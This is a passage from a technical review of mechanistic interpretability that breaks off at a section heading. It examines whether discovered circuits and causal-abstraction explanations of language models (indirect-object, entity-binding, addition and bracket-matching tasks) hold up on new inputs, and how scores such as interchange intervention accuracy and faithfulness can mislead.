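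The ablation causes this. The published circuit specifies which words each head may receive information from. Only the second "John" has a path through the duplicate-token heads, because on the original sentences no other word's path mattered much. When researchers test the circuit, they ablate all the other paths, including the one that would carry the information that Mary is repeated. The circuit therefore detects only John's repetition, so it suppresses John and outputs Mary. One inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit.

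Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits that GPT-2 uses on the new sentences and found the same 26 heads. The original circuit has 110 connections, and they had to add 10 for the second mention of Mary and 10 more for the third. With these additions, the circuits' gap falls to 77 percent of the model's for two mentions and 79 percent for three. The circuits now do slightly worse than the model, as the original circuit does on the sentences it was found on.

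Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. This is true of the heads, which keep their functions, but not of the published circuit or the three-step algorithm. The added connections carry the signal the algorithm needs to suppress Mary, and the original sentences could not have revealed them because Mary is never repeated there. On the new sentences, the model suppresses both names to some degree. It does better when the recipient's name comes first, and one early head attends mostly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues do not fully explain how the model chooses between the names, and leave that to later work.

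### Poor fit on ordinary sentences

A circuit can also disagree with its model on sentences from the original templates. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such cases in three published circuits:

- the indirect-object circuit.
- the greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 Small. It completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.
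- the docstring circuit, in a four-layer model. It names the next parameter in the description of a Python function.

Disagreement here is the KL divergence, which is 0 if the circuit gives every possible next word the same probability as the model does. A divergence of 5 means, roughly, that the circuit gives the model's preferred words 1/150 of the probability the model gives them.

They ablated the parts outside a circuit by replacing their activations with those from a replacement sentence. In the main experiment, this could be any sentence from the same task, with different names, place and object. They justify this by saying that the proposed algorithm doesn't depend on places or objects. In a second experiment, they followed the original, gentler procedure, in which the replacement sentence differs only in the details that matter for the task. Each experiment covered a million pairs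 of sentences.

| Circuit | Mean, any replacement | Maximum, any replacement | Mean, matched replacement | Maximum, matched replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |

With matched replacements, average fit is far better, but the indirect-object circuit still fails badly on a few sentences. In one ordinary sentence, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house, and then "Jacob gave a necklace to" someone. The model's top answer is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob" by a wide margin. The 99th percentile of the divergence is 2.49, so such failures are rare and would not show up in an average.

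The harsher experiment produced different errors. For "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the circuit's top answer was "them". That answer fits the replacement sentence, "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to", so parts outside the circuit influence the answer. However, the matched figures are more reliable, because the largest divergences in this experiment are hard to reconcile with the outputs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list. In two of the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer was the right name. A divergence above 13 would mean that the circuit gives that name several hundred thousand times less probability than the model does, which is impossible for the top choice among about 50,000 words.

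Sentences about a kiss or a necklace were common among the worst cases. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They did not test this, and their sentences used only eight objects.

The greater-than circuit held up much better. In the harsher experiment, its worst cases were predictable. They paired a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid endings, with a replacement ending in 01, which leaves almost all of them. In the matched experiment, the largest disagreement came on sentences with the year 1520, where the model's top predictions are 30, 25 and 40 and the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22, though all six are correct.

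Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso took a random sample of sentence pairs and picked the worst. They did not search for adversarial inputs, although the paper's title suggests they did. The maxima are therefore lower limits on how badly the circuits can fail.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied stricter tests to the same three circuits, again on data from the original tasks. One test checks whether the circuit and the model outperform each other equally often. Another checks whether the performance of what remains after removing the circuit is independent of the model's performance. A third checks for unnecessary connections. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three, and the docstring circuit passed only the third. Circuits that programmers built into a model by hand passed all three. Shi and colleagues stress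 that the discovered circuits are still far better than random parts of the model. Since a circuit may fit imperfectly even on familiar inputs, a low score on new inputs is hard to interpret without the score on familiar ones.

### Simplified models that fail, or succeed, where the original does not

An explanation can also simplify a component instead of selecting a subset of components. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested such simplifications on small language models they trained on sequences of brackets, such as "{}({}())". The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. The trained models seem to do this with one layer that computes how deeply each bracket is nested and a second that uses this depth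 to attend to the right bracket.

The model's second layer computes attention by comparing lists of numbers, one for each position. Friedman and colleagues kept only the few directions in which these lists varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose patterns of opening and closing had occurred in training. On sequences with unfamiliar patterns, the original still answered almost perfectly, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it. On sequences nested more than 10 deep, the original was right about 75 percent of the time. A version with eight directions was wrong in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

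Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that does not depend on any data. A model normally spreads its attention over several positions, but they put all of it on the position with the highest weight, as the idealized algorithm would. This version matched the original on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but did slightly better on deeper nesting. In those cases, the original often gives the right bracket the most attention but gives other brackets enough to make its answer wrong. Someone who relied on the idealized algorithm would expect the network to generalize better than it does.

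The two kinds of error have different causes. The directions with the most variation in the training data capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but miss finer ones that the network needs on harder inputs. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data could close some of the gap. If so, this error comes partly from the researchers' choice of data, as it did in Grant and colleagues' experiments with alignments. More varied data would not fix the error from idealized attention, because the idealization leaves out a real imperfection of the network.

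A simplified model sometimes matches the original as well on new inputs as on familiar ones. Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals about equally well on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, but less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap between languages was widest for predictions that depend on an exact match with earlier text. When they simplified a head that copied names from earlier in the code, the model's prediction stayed the same for 75 percent of repeated names in Java, but for as few as 61 percent in other languages.

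### Circuits compared across 136 pairs of task variants

These early studies each covered one or a few circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared many circuits, all of which they found by the same method. They used GPT-2 Small, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and four tasks:

- **Indirect objects**, as above.
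- **Entity binding.** The model reads a list such as "The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H" and must complete "Box E contains the".
- **Addition**, such as "10 + 50 =".
- **Sequence completion**, in which the model continues a repeated list of names.

They wrote several variants of each task that keep its logic but change one feature, such as the wording, the number of items or the kind of label. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer, and kept the top 5 percent of connections as the circuit. They then tested each circuit on 200 new prompts from its own variant and on the prompts of the other variants, using Mueller and colleagues' faithfulness score, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

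Let f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ) be the score of the circuit found on variant i when tested on variant j. Its shortfall is

Δ = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ).

The transfer fails if Δ exceeds a noise floor. Rai and colleagues set the floor by repeatedly resampling the test prompts and recording how much a circuit's score on its own variant changed.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
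|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions. But about three quarters of all pairs come from entity binding, and many of those involve the same few circuits, so the totals are weak evidence about tasks in general. Circuits for sequence completion do transfer reliably, at least between the three variants that Rai and colleagues tried.

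One of the largest failures is on an entity-binding task in Qwen. Each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, and the variants differ only in which position the question asks about. On questions about the eighth object, the circuit found on those questions scores 0.93, but the circuit found on questions about the first object scores 0.27. In the main text, Rai and colleagues give the first-object circuit's score on its own questions as 0.93, but in their full results it is 0.80. Qwen answered at least 96 percent of questions correctly at each of the three positions for which they report accuracy, so the later positions are not simply harder. Earlier work that they cite had found three interacting mechanisms for this task.

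The circuits' connections also differ more as the positions get further apart. Rai and colleagues measure overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The overlap is between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighboring positions, but only 0.41 for the first and eighth.

### Other explanations for a failed transfer

A failed transfer may mean that the model uses different mechanisms for the two variants, but it may also come from how Rai and colleagues found or scored the circuits. No transferred circuit scores below 0.90, and in the two pairs where transfer fails in only one direction, the shortfall is about 0.03. Shortfalls this small count as failures because the noise floor for addition is also very low.

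The scoring rule also treats a higher score as better, even above 1, where the circuit outperforms the model. One of the seven pairs that fail in both directions is the third and eighth positions in Qwen. On questions about the third position, the eighth-position circuit scores 0.96 and the third-position circuit scores 1.08. The transferred circuit is closer to the model, but the rule counts this as a failure. If the rule compared distances from 1, the pair would fail in only one direction.

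The rule can also wrongly count a transfer as successful. On sentences that mention Mary twice, Nainani and colleagues scored the original indirect-object circuit at 1.285 and the circuit with the added connections at about 0.77. By the 2026 rule, the original circuit would transfer successfully, even though it outperforms the model only because of the ablation.

The noise floor reflects the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, which also matters. Two circuits that Rai and colleagues found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58. For circuits from different variants, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transfer in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transfer in one, and 0.45 for pairs that fail in both. Two random sets of connections of the same size would overlap by 0.026. One-way pairs therefore share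 almost as many connections as two circuits for the same variant, and only the pairs that fail in both directions clearly share fewer.

**Circuit size.** A circuit with all of a model's connections is the model itself, so it transfers perfectly. If a circuit made of the 5 percent of connections most important for one variant fails on another, it lacks some connections that the other variant needs. For some variants, 5 percent is too few even for their own prompts. In Qwen, the circuit found on lists of three objects scores 0.41 on such lists, while the circuit found on lists of eight scores 1.55 on them. If the three-object circuit fails on longer lists, the cause may be a poor circuit rather than a difference in how Qwen handles longer lists.

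**Choice of ablation.** One of the variants closely resembles the sentences that mention Mary twice. It adds that Mary "was talking on the phone" before John gives the drink. In GPT-2, the circuit found on ordinary sentences scores 0.61 on this variant, while the variant's own circuit scores 0.56. The circuit transfers, but unlike the original circuit, it does not outperform the model. This is probably because Rai and colleagues ablate with a replacement sentence that changes only the second "John". That sentence still mentions Mary twice, so the ablated parts keep the signal that Nainani and colleagues' mean ablation removed. With the same model and almost the same sentences, the score was well above 1 under Nainani and colleagues' procedure and well below 1 under Rai and colleagues' procedure.

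**Method of discovery.** The main results rely on a fast approximation of each connection's effect. A cruder approximation often produced circuits that failed even on the variants they were found on, so Rai and colleagues do not treat transfer failures in circuits found this way as evidence about mechanisms. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2, they also measured the effects directly by ablating one connection at a time.

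The failure least affected by these doubts occurs when "Mary" and "John" become "Person X" and "Person Y". Transfer then fails in both directions in all three models, and the overlap is between 0.30 and 0.39. With direct ablation in GPT-2, the circuit found on names scores 0.62 on letters, compared with 0.90 for the circuit found on letters. On names, the letter circuit scores 0.65 and the name circuit 0.94. The three-step algorithm treats names and letters the same way, so either the model carries it out differently for each, or it does not use the algorithm for both.

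### What transfer in one direction suggests

Rai and colleagues suggest that when a circuit transfers in only one direction, the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, or the two may be distinct but share some parts. Inclusion fits best when one variant is a harder form of the other. In one variant, three people go to the store and two of them give a drink to the third, so the model has to rule out two names. In Llama, the circuit found on these three-name sentences scores 0.98 on ordinary two-name sentences, higher than the two-name circuit's 0.90. The two-name circuit scores only 0.57 on three-name sentences, compared with 0.98 for the three-name circuit. The asymmetry is weaker in Qwen. Nainani and colleagues' enlarged circuits are similar, since each contains the whole circuit for the simpler sentences.

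For other pairs, the weak circuits described above explain the results equally well. In a test that bears on this, Rai and colleagues recorded which connections contributed most for each prompt, then grouped similar prompts without using the variant labels, although they fixed the number of groups in advance. They found a separate circuit for each group and repeated the procedure with random groups. For the seven pairs that fail in both directions, similar prompts mostly came from the same variant. In four of these pairs, each group's circuit clearly explained a different variant, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced such a division in only two pairs. For pairs that fail in only one direction, grouping by similarity was not consistently better than grouping at random.

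Transfer in only one direction is therefore weak evidence that a model uses separate mechanisms. Even failure in both directions does not necessarily mean the mechanisms are unrelated. In the seven pairs, the transferred circuits score between 0.39 and 0.96. When Rai and colleagues tested circuits on an entirely different task, the scores ranged from −0.47 to 0.55. Most variants of a task seem to use many of the same components, but not all.

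### One faithful circuit for two unrelated tasks

Rai and colleagues show that a circuit can be faithful to all the inputs in a dataset even when the model does not handle them all in the same way. They mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal parts, found a single circuit in Llama for the mixture, and compared it with circuits of the same size for each task.

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
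|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, half each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, but the mixed circuit explains each task at least as well as that task's own circuit, by combining connections from both. Of its connections, 28 percent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent in neither. The discovery method averages each connection's importance over all prompts, so a connection that matters a lot for only half of them can still rank in the top 5 percent.

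The same thing happened with indirect objects and sequence completion in GPT-2. The sequence circuit scored −0.47 on indirect objects, worse than a model with everything ablated, but the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Measuring each connection's effect by direct ablation gave a similar result. However, with the cruder approximation, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding in Llama scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

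In these experiments, the researchers knew that the dataset contained two tasks. In an ordinary study, all the prompts carry one task label, and researchers could not tell from a high faithfulness score whether the model processed them in one way or several.

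## Different mechanisms for different inputs

Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit scored well even though Llama handles addition and entity binding with largely different components. A mediocre score can mislead in the opposite direction, because the proposed algorithm may be exactly right on some inputs and wrong on the rest. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which describes a way to split a network's weights into mechanisms, assumes that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. If so, a researcher who tests one algorithm on all inputs may be averaging over inputs where the network runs that algorithm and inputs where it does something else.

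### How one score hides two groups

Suppose a researcher tests 200 inputs that fall into two groups of 100. Swaps within a group always succeed, and swaps between groups always fail. Half of the 40,000 pairs of base and source inputs fall within a group, so the IIA is 0.5. If instead every swap had an independent 50 percent chance of success, the IIA would again be about 0.5, but there would be no group of inputs on which the algorithm describes the network.

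The two cases differ only in which swaps fail. A researcher can see the difference by linking two inputs whenever swaps between them succeed in both directions. In the first case, this produces two sets of 100 inputs, and within each set every input is linked to every other. In the second case, only a quarter of the pairs are linked, and the largest fully linked set typically contains six or seven inputs.

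*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) raises the same problem for an IIA of 70 percent, which could mean that the algorithm is a mostly correct account of the network or a completely misleading one.

### The largest consistent set of inputs

An early solution was to look for a set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tried this on the language model BERT in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. The task was to determine whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. The proposed algorithm determines which of the two words is more general, then reverses the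 relation if the sentences contain "not".

Geiger, Richardson and Potts swapped the activations at one location for every pair among 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps. A step-by-step search then found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples on which BERT always agreed with the algorithm. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 members would be less than one hundred-millionth. The largest set makes sense linguistically, because it involves only 13 of the 69 specific words in the data, but it covers less than 4 percent of the examples. They note that BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, which a test of one location would miss.

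Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used the size of the largest consistent set as a measure of fit. They used harder sentence pairs, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. For each variable and location, they ran all million swaps among 1,000 examples, counting only examples that the network answered correctly. They linked two examples if the swaps succeeded in both directions, then looked for the largest clique, a set in which every example is linked to every other. BERT had a sizable clique for almost every variable. The cliques were much smaller in an older type of network, which got 46 percent of test examples right, compared with 88 percent for BERT.

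A set can also pass this test trivially. If the variable has the same value on every input in the set, the algorithm predicts that no swap will change the answer, so even a location with no influence on the output would pass. Geiger and colleagues therefore required at least one pair for which the algorithm predicts a change. They also limited their conclusions to the inputs in the set.

The measure is very sensitive to isolated failures. Suppose 100 inputs are divided into 50 pairs, and swaps fail only within these pairs. About 99 percent of all possible pairs are still linked, but a clique can include only one input from each failing pair, so the largest clique has 50 inputs. Pîslar and colleagues call the test too rigid for this reason.

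### Combining several algorithms

An alternative, the combined causal model, allows some failures and more than one algorithm. It divides the inputs into groups and assigns an algorithm to each group. On any input, only the assigned algorithm's variables are active, and all others have an empty value.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. The trained model gives the right sum on all 1,000 inputs. At every layer, they used distributed alignment search to look for seven possible intermediate values: each number, the sum of each pair, and the full sum. Up to layer 4, the search found the three separate numbers. By layer 11, it found only the full sum. In between, the separate numbers and the partial sums all had intermediate scores. X + Y scored highest among the partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right,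 so it can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

The full sum had a perfect score in every layer, but this reveals little. An algorithm that computes the answer in one step and then outputs it makes no claim about how the network adds. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model and use it for inputs that no other algorithm explains. They then define two quantities:

- **Strength** is the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial algorithm.
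- **Faithfulness** is the IIA on the inputs assigned to each algorithm. It is not the faithfulness score used for circuits.

In one of their illustrations, a combined model adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, Y and Z first if X is 4, 5 or 6, and uses the trivial model for larger X. Its strength is 0.6, because X is at most 6 in 600 of the 1,000 inputs. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. Assigning every input to "add X and Y first" gives full strength but risks many failed swaps.

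To find good divisions, Pîslar and colleagues set a minimum faithfulness. For each algorithm, they sort the inputs by how often their swaps succeed and add them to a group one at a time, stopping before the group's IIA drops below the minimum. They keep the largest group, remove its inputs and repeat the search on the rest. In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations explained more inputs than any single algorithm when the minimum was between 0.9 and 1, but not when it was 0.8.

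The second task was to evaluate expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". GPT-2 again learned to answer all 64 inputs correctly. It could evaluate them from the inside out, or first move the outer "not" inside the brackets, which turns the example into "X or not Y". In layer 10, no single algorithm explained more than 50 percent of the inputs with full faithfulness. One combination of algorithms reached 75 percent by using the value of X before its own "not" for some inputs and the value after it for others. Another combination reached 88 percent. For some inputs it used whether X has a "not", and for others it used the value of the first term after the outer "not" is moved inside.

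These percentages count inputs, but the procedure checks only swaps within a group. Eighty-eight percent is 56 inputs, and neither group can have more than 32 because no single algorithm explained more than half of the inputs. Swaps within the groups therefore make up at most 39 percent of all combinations of base and source. Pîslar and colleagues also measured the result on the same swaps they used to form the groups. Choosing among several algorithms gives a search more chances to fit each input, so strength would increase somewhat even if the network had no separate mechanisms.

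### The interchangeability graph

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, return to the graph of successful swaps, but add a test on new inputs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its own mistakes do not count against the algorithm.
2. Find an alignment for one of the algorithm's variables, by distributed alignment search or another method.
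3. Run swaps between all pairs of inputs and link two inputs if both directions succeed. In this interchangeability graph, look for large sets in which at least 98 percent of pairs have a link. The remaining inputs form a group of their own.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The 98 percent threshold solves the problem of isolated failures. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, so the search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links, adds inputs one by one, and keeps the largest result. It may miss larger sets.

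The classifier can use features that a person has labeled, such as an item's position in a list, or features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. Li and colleagues tried the procedure on a logic task, on a subspace for the languages of cities, and on entity binding, where earlier work provides an independent check.

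### Three ways to find an item in a list

One example of an entity-binding prompt is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Earlier research had suggested that language models find the position of the relevant clause, here the second, and retrieve the answer from that position. The strongest evidence for this positional algorithm came from lists of two or three clauses, and it fit poorly on lists of seven.

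*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) compares it with two alternatives. A lexical mechanism looks for the clause that contains the word in the question. A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer. A model that reads from left to right needs something like this pointer to answer "Who loves tea?" after "Tim loves tea", because it has not yet read "tea" when it processes "Tim", so it cannot mark "Tim" as the person who loves tea.

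The experiment uses pairs of inputs for which the three mechanisms predict different answers. For example, the base input is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source input is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The swap copies the activations at the last word of the source into the base, just before the model retrieves the answer.

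| Mechanism | What the swap transfers | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second clause | jam |
| Lexical | the clause with "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

Without the swap, the answer is "tea", so each outcome indicates a different mechanism. But "pie" is also the source's answer, so the swap might have copied the answer itself. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used sources whose answer, such as "cod", does not appear in the base. The model did not answer "cod" after these swaps, as expected if the swap transferred a pointer to a word missing from the base. One layer later, the same swap did produce "cod", so the model can give an answer that is missing from the text.

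In lists of 20 clauses, Google's Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last clauses. In the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20 percent of answers. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the predicted position, so the model still seems to track position roughly. For these middle clauses, the model also relied on the other mechanisms, depending on where the answer stood in its clause. It mainly used the reflexive pointer when the answer came first, the lexical mechanism when it came last, and both when it came in between.

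Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested two of the models on ten tasks and on lists of 3 to 20 clauses. The positional algorithm became less reliable in the middle of the list as the lists grew longer. The studies of very short lists had therefore tested it where it works best.

### One mixture or several mechanisms

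Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in a formula that scores each clause i in a list of n clauses:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex(i_L) · [i = i_L] + w_ref(i_R) · [i = i_R].

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centered on i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P/n. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w control how much each mechanism contributes, and the lexical and reflexive weights can differ from clause to clause.

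The formula was fitted to the results of swaps in Gemma and tested on held-out combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. The similarity measure is 1 if the predicted and actual probabilities are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The columns give the answer's position within its clause.

| Formula | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
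| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, exact clause | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for all clauses | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The exact positional algorithm averages 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every clause the same probability. But replacing the exact position with a bell curve raises the score considerably, even without the other mechanisms. Much of the original algorithm's failure comes from assuming that the model represents position exactly. The probabilities in this test are averages over 150 swaps, so they do not show whether the model spreads its probability across clauses on each prompt or puts most of it on a wrong clause that varies between prompts.

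According to this formula, Gemma uses all three mechanisms throughout a list rather than switching from one to another partway through, but their influence and precision change gradually. The mixture also depends on the surrounding text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the clauses, the pattern at first stayed much the same, even with ten times as much text. With about 10,000 words and word fragments of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and the positional signal almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

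### Regrouping the same task in Gemma

Li and colleagues tested the exact positional algorithm in the same model, using lists of ten clauses such as "John fills a cup with beer" and questions such as "Who filled the cup?" Gemma answered more than 98 percent of the questions correctly. For 512 correctly answered prompts, they swapped the whole activation vector at the last position in layer 15.

Only 24 percent of the pairs had a link. The search found a well-explained group consisting mostly of questions about the first three clauses and the last (positions 0, 1, 2 and 9). The other group consisted mostly of questions about positions 3 to 8. Li and colleagues then trained two classifiers and ran swaps between new prompts that each classifier assigned to the well-explained group.

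| Classifier uses | IIA on new prompts | Pairs with a link |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the clause | 90% | 81% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 98% | 97% |

The two columns largely measure the same thing. A link requires two successful swaps. If each swap succeeds independently 90 percent of the time, both succeed 81 percent of the time.

The failed swaps in the middle of the list are at least partly systematic. Because the swap copies the whole vector, it also transfers any lexical signal or reflexive pointer from the source, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results suggest that the model often uses these instead of position. The graph shows where the positional algorithm fails, but identifying what the model does there required inputs designed to separate the three mechanisms.

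Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by their most important connections, without any swaps between prompts, and found a similar division in Qwen for lists of eight objects. One group contained 54 prompts, all about the first object, and another contained 58, of which 56 were about the last. Prompts about the six middle objects were spread over the remaining groups. The second and third objects therefore belong with the middle ones in Qwen, but with the first in Gemma. The two studies used different models, list lengths and criteria, and if the mixture changes gradually, the boundary should depend on such choices.

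### When a partition is a discovery

Any search for inputs on which an algorithm fits will find some, even in random data, as the example with 200 inputs shows. The method therefore guarantees a high IIA within the chosen group, so other evidence is needed to show that the network uses the algorithm on those inputs.

The size of the set is one source of evidence. Geiger, Richardson and Potts found sets far larger than random swaps would produce. This rules out pure noise, but a location that carries some other regular signal could also produce large sets.

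The classifier provides a stronger test. If the groups in Gemma had been accidents of the sample, the new prompts selected by the classifier would have had links about as often as any others, in 24 percent of pairs rather than 81 or 97 percent. The position rule is also too simple to overfit the sample, because there are only 1,024 ways to divide ten positions into two groups, compared with 2⁵¹² ways to divide 512 prompts. Pîslar and colleagues' groups for the logic task are much harder to judge, because they are lists of inputs with no rule that predicts membership. The task has only 64 possible inputs, so there are no new ones to test.

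The classifier test is limited because its new prompts were of the same kind as the old ones, with ten clauses each. Position becomes less reliable in the middle of a list as the list grows, so a rule learned on ten clauses may not hold for twenty. A classifier can also raise the IIA by selecting fewer prompts, so the IIA is informative only alongside the share of prompts selected.

Li and colleagues conclude from the autoencoder classifier's higher score that the model's activations encode the difference between the groups. That is plausible, but a domain restriction stated this way is hard to use, because one must run the network on a prompt and inspect the activations to learn whether the algorithm applies. The position rule is less accurate, but anyone can apply it by reading the prompt.

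Gur-Arieh and colleagues had described the difference between the ends and the middle before Li and colleagues built their graph, so the regrouping is mainly a successful test of the procedure on a known answer. The procedure formed the groups without the positions, which were needed only to describe the groups afterward.

### Groups that differ only on the surface

A partition based on circuits needs a further check, because different circuits can perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows this with a copying task. A model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and must continue with "D". The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and used each band, plus a mixed control set, to extract 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

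The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare words were larger, but these differences don't show that the models copy rare words in a special way. Connections found only in one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In all models except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance, and swaps between bands worked. Even repeated extractions from the same band gave different circuits. The paper calls this phantom specialization, meaning that several sets of connections do the same job and small differences in the inputs affect which set the discovery method finds.

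The researchers trained small networks on a task with two rules to check that their tests could detect a real difference. After one cue, the network must copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it must ignore the prompt and use a memorized pairing. In six of these networks, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. The researchers' tests detected differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits.

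*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt in the indirect-object task. These circuits fall into families grouped by sentence template, including the order in which the two names first appear. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that this work did not test whether a circuit from one family also works on prompts from another. The families might therefore reflect different mechanisms or only different traces of the same one.

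The interchangeability graph records swaps between all pairs of inputs, so it includes swaps between groups. However, a failed swap between groups does not prove that the network uses two mechanisms. As Grant and colleagues showed, a swap can create a state that no input produces, and this is more likely when the base and source inputs are very different. The network could also use the same mechanism for both groups but encode the variable differently in each, so that a value copied from one group has no meaning in the other.

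## Perfect fit on a restricted set of inputs without the right variable

Researchers who limit an algorithm to a group of inputs usually justify the limit by the algorithm's high score within that group. But the score may be high only because the group leaves out the inputs on which a wrong algorithm would fail. In that case, the algorithm matches every output and every swap within the group even though it has the wrong variable.

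### Two inputs that are always equal

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, gives a minimal example. It describes a causal model M with five variables, each 0 or 1. X₁ and X₂ are the inputs, X₅ is the output, and the mechanisms are

X₃ = X₁, X₄ = X₂, X₅ = X₃.

The output depends on X₁ alone, because nothing uses X₄. The post then assumes that the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

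The proposed algorithm is a chain of three variables, with Y₂ = Y₁ and Y₃ = Y₂. The alignment maps X₂ to Y₁, X₃ to Y₂ and X₅ to Y₃. This account falsely implies that X₂ drives the output.

To test it, one sets X₃ in the model, translates the result, and compares it with the algorithm's result when Y₂ is set to the same value.

| Input and intervention | Model (X₁ to X₅) | Translated | Algorithm (Y₁ to Y₃) |
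|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), none | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0), X₃ set to 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1), X₃ set to 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0), none | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first three rows match, and so do the remaining cases with equal inputs, so the IIA on these inputs is 1. The account fails on the last row, which uses an input outside the permitted set. If all four inputs were equally common, the IIA would be 0.5.

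The interventions miss the error because they overwrite X₃, which tests what happens after X₃ but not where its value comes from. Only the inputs could reveal where it comes from, and on (0, 0) and (1, 1) the instructions "take the first input" and "take the second input" give the same value.

### Adding the condition to the explanation

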